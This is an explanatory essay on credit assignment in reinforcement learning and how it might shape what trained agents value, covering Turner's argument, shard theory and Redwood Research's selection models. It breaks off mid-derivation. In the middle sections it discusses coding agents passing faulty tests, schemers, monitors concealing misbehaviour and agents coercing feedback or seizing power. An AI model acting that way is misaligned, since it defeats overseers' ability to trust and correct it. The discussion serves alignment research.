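# How credit assignment shapes what a trained agent values

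## Reward, credit and what it means for an agent to value something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a score. The agent takes an action in some situation, called a state, and the action changes the state. At some point the agent receives a reward, a number that grades how things went. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A language model might receive 1 when an automatic checker accepts its answer to a maths problem. The agent learns a policy, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes as a rule of behaviour. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which uses a long list of adjustable numbers,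 called weights, to turn an observation into a probability for each available action. A training update is a small change to those weights after some experience.

Credit assignment is the step in training that determines how a reward changes an agent's weights. A single reward may arrive after hundreds of actions, each produced by many internal computations, so the training procedure needs a way to divide credit among those actions and computations. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, posed the problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues find that, more than sixty years later, researchers share an informal notion of credit but have no settled mathematical definition.

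Engineers mostly care about credit assignment because doing it poorly slows learning. But if credit assignment determines which of an agent's internal computations grow stronger, it could also shape what the agent pursues outside the situations it trained in.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

Policy-gradient methods are a common family of update rules, and their basic form is short. Let the agent act, see how things turn out, and shift the weights so that actions that went better than expected become more probable:

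Δθ = α × A × ∇θ log π(a | s)

θ stands for all the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a it took in state s. The advantage A is how much better that action turned out than the agent could expect on average in that state. The gradient ∇θ has one entry per weight, which measures how much log π(a | s) would rise if that weight rose slightly.

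The gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to make this action more likely. A positive advantage, A, moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. The outcome affects the update only through A, which sets the update's sign and overall size for a given action. The gradient alone determines how much each weight moves relative to the others. The agent need not observe the reward, since the training procedure can compute A afterward.

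### Credit over time and credit inside the network

That formula contains two problems. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines temporal credit assignment as working out which actions in a sequence contributed to an outcome, and structural credit assignment as working out which of the internal decisions that produced an action should get the credit for it. Each action in an episode has its own A, and choosing those numbers is the temporal problem. The gradient handles structural credit assignment.

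Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate temporal credit with a small decision tree in which the agent's first move alone determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. Ideally, that move would get all the credit. A crude rule gives every move in a winning episode the same credit, so it strengthens the irrelevant later moves too. These updates cancel on average, because the agent sometimes makes one irrelevant move and sometimes the other. In a finite training run they may not cancel, and the agent can end up with a firm preference that nothing in the task supports. Discount factors, eligibility traces and learned critics are all better ways to assign credit.

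Neural networks assign structural credit through backpropagation. A forward pass computes the activity of every unit from the input to the output. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the result. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats backpropagation as the standard example of structural credit and temporal-difference learning as the standard example of temporal credit. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction of future reward using the next prediction. Animals also face the structural problem. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) describes an animal that has to credit the cue that led to the reward and ignore a distractor that happened to be there.

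Temporal and structural credit assignment are not entirely separate problems. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which calls structural credit "spatial", points out that backpropagation through time, a method for training networks with memory, treats time steps as extra layers. This turns a temporal problem into a structural one.

Backpropagation computes exactly how sensitive the action's probability is to a small change in each weight. This gradient does not measure whether the computation running through a weight was the reason the action led to reward.

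### Two features and one reward

A very small agent makes the gap visible. Suppose it can press a lever or not, and it receives two inputs: x1 is the strength of a lamp and x2 the strength of a tone. It presses with probability

p = sigmoid(w1x1 + w2x2),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns 0 into 0.5. Whenever the agent earns a reward, the lamp and the tone are both on. For an agent of this kind that has just pressed, the gradient entry for each weight is (1 − p) times the matching input.

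Both weights start at zero, so p = 0.5, and both inputs are 1. The agent presses, the advantage is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The agent would now press with probability 0.56 if only the lamp or only the tone were on.

If the input encodes the tone as 2 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, the lamp's weight again rises by 0.25. The tone's weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Because this larger weight also multiplies a larger input, the agent now presses the lever with probability 0.73 when only the tone is present, against 0.56 when only the lamp is. With more training, the tone's weight stays at twice the lamp's and its contribution to the decision at four times the lamp's, as long as the two always appear together.

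Nothing in the reward favoured the tone, so the whole difference came from how the agent represented its inputs. In a large network, nobody is given a list of the features and their strengths. These depend on the architecture, earlier training and chance, and they change during learning. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to know what the agent has learned, and someone has to test it.

### Testing for a value

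A usable definition of valuing has to rest on tests. An agent values an outcome to the extent that the prospect of that outcome guides its choices in many situations, including new ones, and stops guiding them when the outcome loses its worth or the agent no longer believes its action leads to the outcome. Valuing in this sense comes in degrees, and the definition does not cover feelings.

The simplest test puts the agent in situations unlike its training, where goals that used to lead to the same action now lead to different ones. For the lever agent, that means switching on the lamp without the tone. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its examples pair a deep value with a shallow feature so that both predict a person's preferences equally well, and in its test questions the two predict different preferences. The nine models followed the deep value less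 often than chance, even when instructed to generalise it. They learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, so this is evidence about how models generalise from ambiguous data, not about reward training.

It is easy to read too much into choices like these. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on grid mazes in which it had to reach a goal square. In one version, the maze held a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers guess that the model has a leftover association between keys and progress in games, but its moves alone cannot show whether it values keys. Lack of ability misleads in the opposite direction, because an agent that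 gets lost looks a lot like one that does not care where it is going. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

Devaluation, a test from animal psychology, lowers the value of an outcome while leaving the situation the same. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away and gave the rats free pellets. Some of the rats were also given injections that made them sick after the pellets, until they would no longer eat them. When the lever came back it delivered nothing, so pressing it could not teach the rats anything new about the pellets. The rats that had stopped eating the pellets pressed less than the others from the start. They had never experienced a press followed by nausea, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the new value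 of the pellets, though some psychologists dispute that reading. An experimenter can run a similar test on a software agent by telling it that the outcome is now worthless and watching its behaviour before any retraining.

An agent may fail a devaluation test because it is acting out of habit, because it hasn't learned that the outcome lost its value, or because it has come to value the pressing itself. With language models, a passed test is also hard to interpret, because their training text is full of people who stop doing things that no longer serve a purpose. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, illustrate this problem with a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read trauma stories and fell after it read relaxation texts. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score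 after reading the same material, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text. For changes in a model's weights, they propose a control called the told copy, which is the same model before training, given a written description of the training history. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment has not shown that training did anything a description could not do. Experiments on reward-trained language models would benefit from this control.

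Another test changes the agent's beliefs about how to reach an outcome without changing the outcome's worth. An agent that values reaching the goal square should take a new route when it comes to believe that the square has moved. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the grid the classifier recovered, so many of the apparent failures look like mistaken beliefs rather than missing goals. Editing those beliefs was harder. When the team copied in activity from runs where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choices changed only if they did so in all layers at once and at particular positions in the text. If an edit has no effect, it may have failed to change the belief. A change in the agent's choices is also ambiguous, because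 a reflex tied to the edited signal could produce it too.

Finally, researchers can look for the goal inside the network. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activity of the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. Increasing activity along this direction suppressed self-correction, while decreasing it made the model backtrack and explore. Training on preferences could also raise activity along the direction for a rewarded behaviour, such as using a certain word, after which the model acted more confidently. Reward therefore left a visible trace in the network, but the direction tracks expected success at whatever the model is doing, which is closer to a critic's estimate than to a goal.

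*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution. It examined a "valence" direction, meant to register good and bad outcomes, in the smaller Qwen3-4B before and after reward training in mazes. After training, the direction predicted the remaining reward better, and removing it shrank the difference between the model's choices after good and bad cues by 19%. But the reading still depended on how an outcome had come about, so it was not a clean measure of what the outcome was worth to the agent.

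### Value, habit and skill

Reward can strengthen skills and habits as well as values. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Skills are abilities. Values and habits are both dispositions, but a value keeps behaviour going through its outcome, whereas a habit needs only its trigger.

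Knowing how to work the lever is a skill, which the rat keeps whether or not it is hungry. If it presses the lever because it wants the pellets that this brings, it is acting on a value. Pressing is a habit if the rat does it because the lever is in front of it and continues after the pellets have become repulsive.

Skills, habits and values can all raise the reward during training, so a rising reward curve doesn't show which of them grew. Asking a language model to perform the task, or offering a trial-and-error learner a reward for it, shows whether the agent has the skill. Devaluation then helps to distinguish a value from a habit. Real agents probably have a mixture, and the tests can give conflicting results. An agent might carry a behaviour into dozens of new settings but keep performing it after its outcome has been devalued, which would suggest a very general habit.

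### Holding the reward fixed

To find out whether changing the credit rule while holding the reward fixed has a predictable effect on the results of these tests, an experimenter can start with two identical copies of an agent, which is possible in software but not in biology. Both copies get the same environment, reward and random seed, and only the division of credit differs. Schulz and Scheuber use an identical copy as the baseline for any claim that a machine's history changed it.

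Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of credit assignment. Agents generate their own experience, so as soon as the two policies diverge, the copies visit different states and learn from different data. To measure the effect of credit alone, an experimenter has to train both copies on the same recorded episodes. Otherwise, part of the measured effect comes from differences in what each agent happened to see.

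For the lever agent, the answer is yes. If the tone is still encoded as 2 but the rule divides each weight's update by the square of the matching input, the tone's weight rises by 0.125 instead of 0.5. The lamp and the tone then have equal influence on the choice, and the tone alone leads to a press with probability 0.56 instead of 0.73. The agent behaves differently in the new situation even though the reward, the experience and the representation are unchanged.

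That agent has only two weights and fixed features, though, and the result covers only one of the tests. The agent doesn't represent the pellet or any other outcome of a press. If the pellet were devalued, it would keep pressing at the same rate until its weights were updated again, so by the standard used for rats, the credit rule has changed the agent's habits.

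## The argument that values come from reinforced computations

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a bolder claim, about networks much larger than the lever agent's. He argued that credit assignment shapes what such an agent comes to value, as well as its habits. He thought a highly capable agent trained on reward would more likely want whatever its strengthened computations were about than want reward itself, as many people expected.

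Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person would qualify if they would happily skip pizza as long as their brain still produced the reward signal that pizza normally triggers. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy from experience without learning to predict what the environment will do next.

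### From updates to values

Turner's first premise is that reward affects the agent only through updates to its weights, which contain no instruction to pursue reward. Once training stops, removing the reward would not change any of the agent's actions, provided the agent never observes it.

The next premise is about what an update strengthens. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led up to it. He corrected this a few months later, because an update can also build new computations. The lever agent's first update, for example, raised two weights that were at zero and so had no influence on the press. Suppose the agent also has a third input, its own forecast of reward, with a strength of 1 and a weight that starts at zero. The first update raises that weight by the same 0.25. A thought about reward can therefore gain influence just by being active at the right moment,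 even if it played no part in the decision.

The conclusion depends on which computations are active when reward arrives, and Turner expected them to be mostly about the task. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is recognising trash and steering an arm, so the updates strengthen rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does. It can then predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, but its training has not made that prediction a reason to press. Turner adds that a robot that plans for less trash has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of picking up trash.

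The argument leaves a gap between a robot that grabs whatever trash comes into view out of habit and one that pursues an outcome by protecting its future trash collection. Varied training might turn the first into the second, since a robot that can plan will find trash in places where a reflex fails. But Turner does not derive that change from the update rule, and the change would depend heavily on the robot's ability to plan.

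The premise about early thoughts is also weaker for language models. In 2022 Turner asked why an untrained agent would be thinking about reward, any more than about the blue walls of the room where it collected trash. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. By the time reward training begins, the model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders. Turner now accepts that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward, and says that experiments have to settle the question.

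### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, applied the same reasoning to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. Turner and Pope call these influences shards. When you see a friend smile, reward circuits in your brain respond, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, you have a friendship shard, which makes you favour plans that involve your friends.

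Shards can also conflict. A student might turn down a prestigious law school for fear that life there would make them more selfish. Shard theorists explain this as the student's other values leading them to avoid a place that would reinforce their selfish value.

Innate reward circuits cannot detect which thoughts led a baby to a lollipop, so shard theorists suggest that the circuits might strengthen every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. Such a crude credit rule would also strengthen many computations that did not contribute to the reward, and a growing child would pick up a wide range of proxies for reward. This part of shard theory links a particular credit rule to particular values, but the rule is hypothetical. Its proponents also admit that it does not explain why older people are often better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after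 the event, since a fixed innate rule should not improve with age.

Reward may not be the only source of these values. Pope told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that a person's values consist partly of the plans that come to mind and partly of how the person ranks them. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion, which would also get her out. Pope also believes that the brain learns mostly by predicting its senses, with a little reinforcement learning on top. If he is right about both, prediction could produce many of the plans that come to mind, and a theory of how credit for reward is assigned would explain only part of how values form.

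*Shard Theory*, a critique from psychology, argues that shard theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which could make value learning less local. For example, people can change their minds about a food by reading about it, with no new reward.

### Four objections

Several researchers replied to Turner that training favours high-reward policies regardless of what those policies represent. Real graders make mistakes, and an agent that understands its grader can exploit them. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's training tasks come with tests that only a wrong answer can pass. An agent that always writes correct code earns reward on 98% of tasks, while one that writes whatever will pass can earn it on all of them. Gradient descent should then push the policy towards writing whatever will pass.

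Turner answers that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their overriding aim. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. This is a good answer when the three always coincide, but it does not cover the 2% of tasks where reward and correct code diverge. The critics are right that training on those tasks favors something other than writing correct code, but that need not be a general interest in reward. A narrow trick for spotting faulty tests would earn just as much reward, and the agent can learn neither until it has tried a wrong answer and been rewarded for it.

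If the robot bumped into its reward button while exploring, credit assignment would reinforce pressing it, and the robot would press it again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do to the robot. After that, he expects the robot to refuse, as many people refuse heroin because they know how it would change them. The human evidence is mixed, since other people try heroin and become addicted.

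In a dispute over a similar case, Turner imagined an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. He argued that it could stay out of the maze to avoid becoming a blueberry-seeker. A critic replied that an agent able to foresee such a large update has in effect foreseen a large reward. EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, would fetch the blueberry. It ranks plans by predicted reward, while Turner's imagined agent ranks them by expected raspberries. The example doesn't show which kind of agent training will produce.

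Turner agrees that some algorithms do pursue reward, such as a planner that searches directly for the actions with the highest reward. The writer Gwern argues that Turner's claim fails even for policy gradients, because they can train a network that runs its own search for reward. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern describes an agent that chooses between two arms, of which only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pick left, and it keeps picking left if the rewards are swapped after training stops. Gwern contrasts this with a recurrent network, which has a memory, trained by the same algorithm but with its past rewards as input and many swaps during training. With its weights frozen, this network tries the wrong arm perhaps five times after a swap and then changes over.

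This is a strong counterexample to the general claim. It also violates Turner's opening premise, because the agent now observes reward as well as being updated by it. Both networks learned by the same credit rule, so the difference in what they pursue came from memory, inputs and training experience, not from the credit rule. Even the recurrent network follows a proxy, because it responds to the payoffs it sees and would pursue false ones if someone showed them to it.

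The remaining objection is about agents that plan. Another participant in that discussion, who had worked on the neuroscience of dopamine, argued that a smart planner picks the option with the highest estimated future reward, so reward is its target. On this view, humans also pursue reward, but do it badly. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, disputes that choosing by estimated reward makes reward the target. Such a planner scores its plans with a learned value function and receives the true reward only after it acts. The learned value and the true reward can differ for anything new. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug can judge it bad and avoid it because of that learned judgement, even though their reward circuits would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction even take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

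Byrnes does not find this reassuring, because each update after an action brings the value function closer to the reward function, mistakes included. If people's feedback is part of the reward, enough training could produce an agent that sees the advantage of forcing them to give good feedback. Stopping the updates early would leave the agent with values that depend on which experiences came first. For planning agents, the amount of credit assignment might matter as much as the rule for assigning it.

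### Reward as evidence

Turner treats reward as a cause of changes in the agent, not as information about what is good. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about value. He starts from a conflict between two roles that people give to reward. As a teaching signal, it has to be simple and innate, like the response to sugar. But reward is also supposed to be what an agent ultimately tries to get, so it has to account for why people pursue science and love as well. If reward is just the innate signal, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it, which is known as wireheading. If reward is the achievement of a person's goals, we still need to explain how the person learned those goals.

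De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are observations of it. He compares this to sight. Light on the retina updates your estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not your retina. A reward that you produced with an electrode is like an optical illusion, which you can discount once you know how it works. Ordinary facts can also count as evidence. For example, you want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. An earlier essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, similarly describes a pleasant first taste of escamoles, an edible insect dish, as updating your beliefs about what you value.

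In the formal version, a parameter θ, hidden from the agent, fixes the basic value uθ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. After each step, the agent receives an observation o and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible values of θ. Simple temporal-difference learning can reach the same estimates by using o in place of reward. This works if the average of o equals uθ for every transition, assuming the agent keeps a separate entry for each state. The estimates go wrong if o is systematically misleading, for instance because sugar triggers it but healthy food has the basic value.

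The protection against wireheading depends on Bayesian updating. If a button always produces a signal of 1, an agent that knows this learns nothing from pressing it, since the signal would be the same for every θ. A temporal-difference learner's update rule doesn't include that knowledge, so each reward raises its estimate of the value of pressing, even if the signal is called "evidence". If de Font-Reaulx's account holds for people, some other process in the brain must reason about where rewards come from.

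### The behavioral selection model

Turner predicts an agent's values from what its computations were about. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, start from the consequences of those computations. In their behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. The pattern's influence is how much those actions would change if it were removed. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. It also has a prior, which covers every other reason to expect it, such as pretraining or the network's bias toward simple solutions. The prior and selection combine roughly as in Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence.

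To apply the model, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram. A coding agent's actions make tests pass, passing the tests earns reward, and reward gives the responsible patterns more influence on the agent that the company eventually deploys, which then affects the world. A pattern that aims at reward will do well. So will one that aims at some distant result of deployment, such as a world full of paperclips, as long as it earns reward as a means to that result. Safety researchers call such an agent a schemer. A patchwork of narrow motives can do equally well if together they produce the same behaviour.

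The motive of wanting to write correct code earns slightly less reward whenever some of the tests are faulty. It may still become dominant if pretraining made it much stronger at the start and reward training was brief. Considering the prior in this way usefully corrects the critics who argued from selection alone. It is also compatible with Turner's point, since the prior includes the thoughts a model already has when reward training begins. However, several very different motives can be equally fit. The prediction then depends entirely on the prior, which nobody knows how to calculate for a large network.

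The basic version also explains little about credit assignment, because it treats an episode's reward as the only cause of selection. Unlike formal selection models, it gives no rate at which a pattern spreads. It is also a poor account of cases where history matters. For example, a model penalized early on for a crude cheat may never try the subtle version that would have earned reward.

### When the unit of credit suggests the goal

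The credit rule has a larger role in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the selection model. A fitness-seeker pursues its own selection or something that directly causes it, such as reward. Exactly what it pursues may depend on the unit that training credits.

In the familiar case, the agent wants reward on the current episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not be the same as a single conversation. If a model writes code and then earns a separate reward for finding faults in it, the writing and the checking are separate episodes. So when a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a monitor that cares only about reward on its own episode gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour. This holds at least while humans can still recognise the misbehaviour and reward the monitor for reporting it.

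An agent might instead care about the credit that its current action will receive. In basic policy-gradient training, this depends on the return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and with no discounting every action then has the same return. Seeking return on the action and seeking reward on the episode lead to identical behaviour, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Ordinary discounting does not set the actions against each other either, because early and late actions weigh the remaining rewards in the same proportions.

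Whether actions share credit can change which plan training favours. Suppose an agent can take an action that an overseer rates at 2, followed by one that earns 0, or an action rated at 1 that allows the next to earn 5. If both actions share credit for the total, training favours the second plan, with 6 points against 2. If each action gets credit only for its own rating, training favours the first. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use separate credit, through a method called MONA, to encourage agents that care only about one action at a time. Such an agent would find it hard to seize power, since it could hardly do so in a single action. However, the agent might still coordinate its separate actions.

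Smaller details of the algorithm could matter too. Many training methods clip updates, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. If clipping made any advantage above 2 count as 2, a gamble with a 10% chance of 30 would count for only 0.2 on average instead of 3. An agent that gambled for high returns would then lose influence to one that took a certain 2, even though the gamble is worth more. GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, would favour an answer that somehow sabotaged its competitors.

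An agent might want to be the one that the company deploys, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish such an agent from a reward-seeker, in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will see this and may decide not to deploy it. An agent that wants deployment should decline the offer. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training the model against bad test results could teach it to be suspicious.

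All of these are idealised types, and Redwood Research regards it as far from certain that any of them will arise. Turner's original objection also applies to the step from "training gives credit to X" to "the agent wants X", because a set of good habits can earn the same credit as a desire for X.

### Predictions that an experiment could refute

An experiment could test Turner's argument by changing only the credit given to thoughts about reward. Two identical copies of a language model would be trained with the same rewards on the same recorded answers, some of which include reasoning about the grader. For one copy, the update would exclude the passages about the grader. Turner's account predicts that this copy will seek reward less than the other in later situations where doing the task and getting reward require different actions. If both copies seek reward equally, crediting those thoughts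 made no difference. The broader claim that reward will not be an agent's primary aim is harder to refute, because it allows for exceptions and Turner does not specify how many would count against it.

Explanations made after the result are not much use here. Ajeya Cotra proposed a demanding standard in *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*. Researchers would show that a pretrained model recognises the colour red, then reward it for approaching red objects. They would predict in advance that it will learn to approach something else, such as purple objects, and then show that it does. Cotra expected most people to think such results very hard to produce. Anyone who claims that a model with a good concept of reward will learn to pursue something else faces the same challenge.

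Shard theory as a whole is compatible with almost any mixture of values, but its guess that crude credit assignment leads to a wide range of values is specific enough to test. An experimenter could widen the credit assignment window when training an artificial agent and count how many irrelevant cues come to influence its choices. If the number did not grow, that would count against the guess.

To test De Font-Reaulx's view, researchers could train an agent with a reward sensor, tell it that the sensor was faulty during half of its training, and observe its choices before any further updates. If the agent treats reward as evidence, it should place less value on whatever it learned to value from the faulty sensor, whereas an agent with only reinforced habits should choose as before. If the agent is a language model, the experiment would need the told-copy control.

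The behavioral selection model predicts that a motive that earns less reward will lose influence as training continues. Researchers could check this by giving an AI model two known motives of measured strength and training it on tasks where one earns more reward. The behavioral selection model is much harder to refute when motives are equally fit, unless its users specify a prior in advance. For fitness-seekers, an obvious experiment is to train two copies of an AI model on the same recorded episodes and ratings, assigning credit across the whole episode for one copy and to each action separately for the other. Both would then face new tasks in which a small sacrifice now brings a larger gain later. If the copies made the same choices, the unit of credit would have had no detectable effect on what they pursue.

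## What discounting, eligibility traces and advantage estimates do in the equations

To give two copies of an agent different credit, an experimenter has to change something in the update rule. For temporal credit, that is the advantage A in the policy-gradient formula. Every training method has to estimate A, because it depends on how things would have gone on average, which an episode doesn't show directly. The methods differ in how they discount delayed rewards, how far they rely on learned predictions, and what they compare an outcome with.

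Some of these choices change which policy is best under the training objective, while others affect only the noise, bias and course of learning. The course of learning can still determine what the agent ends up doing if several policies earn equal reward, if training stops early or if the learned predictions are wrong.

### Discounting can change the best plan

Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after ten steps. The delayed reward is worth 3γ¹⁰, so the two options are equally good when γ is about 0.896. At γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 2.71, so the best policy waits. At γ = 0.85, the same delayed reward is worth 0.59, so the best policy takes the immediate reward.

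As a rule of thumb, rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. That is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An experimenter who wants an agent to ignore distant consequences can lower γ.

Engineers often use a discount for a different reason, to reduce noise in the update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, wanted their simulated robots to collect as much total undiscounted reward as possible. They still set γ below 1 in the update, because rewards far in the future are a noisy guide to whether an action was good. As a side effect, this biases training towards early rewards. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give a small example in which an agent can get a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 0.5, training drives the agent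 to take the 1 every time, which gives the lowest possible total reward. Raising γ fixes that example, but for any γ below 1 a long enough delay brings the problem back.

### The discount that practice leaves out

The textbook gradient for discounted reward is the average over episodes of

Σₜ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the discounted return to expect after taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Discounting enters this formula twice. Inside Q, it depends on the delay between the action and the reward. The outer factor γᵗ depends on the delay between the start of the episode and the action. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor would multiply an update at step 500 by less than 0.01, so the agent would learn very little about the later part of a long task. Nota and Thomas checked eight popular algorithms and found that all of them leave the outer factor out of the policy update.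 Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out.

Without the outer factor, the update need not be the gradient of anything. An objective is like the height of a landscape, and its gradient is the slope. On any smooth landscape, the change in the eastward slope as you step north equals the change in the northward slope as you step east. Nota and Thomas constructed a task with two choices in a row, each with its own weight, in which these two changes differ by

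(1 − γ) × σ′(θ₁) × σ′(θ₂),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function. The difference is positive whenever γ is below 1, so no landscape has these slopes. The agent is not climbing towards more discounted reward, more total reward or more of any other fixed quantity.

In another of their examples, the practical formula leads the agent to learn the wrong action. A single weight controls the agent's choice in every state, so the agent tends towards always choosing action 1 or always choosing action 2. Action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100, while action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. Let γ be 0, so that each choice gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first state pushes the weight towards action 1, which earns 2 more there. The second state pushes it twice as hard towards action 2, which earns 4 more there. The textbook formula multiplies the second push by γ, which is 0, so the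 agent learns action 1. The practical formula keeps the second push at full strength, so the agent learns action 2. It then earns −1 on the first step and −99 in total, which is the worst result it could learn to produce, with or without discounting.

With the same task and reward, one factor in the credit rule can therefore reverse what the agent learns to do. The example requires several states to share one weight, but neural networks routinely share weights this way, and Nota and Thomas say they can construct similar cases with γ at 0.99 or higher. Still, algorithms that omit the factor work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the practical update as a biased approximation to the gradient of total reward, which is usually what engineers want to maximize. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods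 under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the gap between the practical and textbook update directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. Large reversals should therefore be less common at the high discount factors in common use.

### Prediction errors and traces

Many methods also train a critic, V(s), to predict the return from each state. After each step, the training procedure can compare the critic's old prediction with what it now has reason to expect:

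δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the temporal-difference error. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted, either because a reward arrived or because the next state has a higher estimated value. If the critic is exactly right, the average δ after an action equals that action's advantage.

The critic learns from the same errors. In the simplest version, each error corrects only the prediction for the state the agent was just in. If a reward comes ten steps after the start, the first episode corrects the last of those states, the second episode corrects the one before it, and the news takes ten episodes to reach the beginning. TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, speeds this up with an eligibility trace. Every state s has a number e(s), which starts at zero. At each step,

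eₜ(s) = γλeₜ₋₁(s), plus 1 if the agent is in s,

V(s) changes by α × δₜ × eₜ(s).

The trace is multiplied by γλ at each step, where γ is the discount and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much faster the trace fades. With γλ = 0.9, a state that the agent visited three steps ago has a trace of 0.73, so it receives 73% of the correction that the current state receives. If the agent also visited that state one step ago, its trace is 0.73 + 0.9 = 1.63. Synapses also appear to keep fading records of their activity.

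The eligibility trace contains no information about cause and effect. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that TD(λ) uses time as its only measure of relevance. Recent events often matter more, but if an agent takes a decisive action and then walks down a long corridor before reaching a reward, TD(λ) will give more credit to the steps in the corridor than to the decisive action.

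### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues used the same idea to credit actions. The error δₜ is already an estimate of the advantage of the action at step t, but it relies heavily on the critic, since it includes only one real reward. Adding the next error gives an estimate with two real rewards:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

The prediction for the state in the middle has cancelled out. Each further error replaces a bit more prediction with a bit more experience, which makes the estimate less biased but noisier. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages all of these estimates, giving the one with k rewards a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The error l steps after the action appears in every estimate with more than l rewards. The weights of those estimates add up to λˡ, so the average simplifies to

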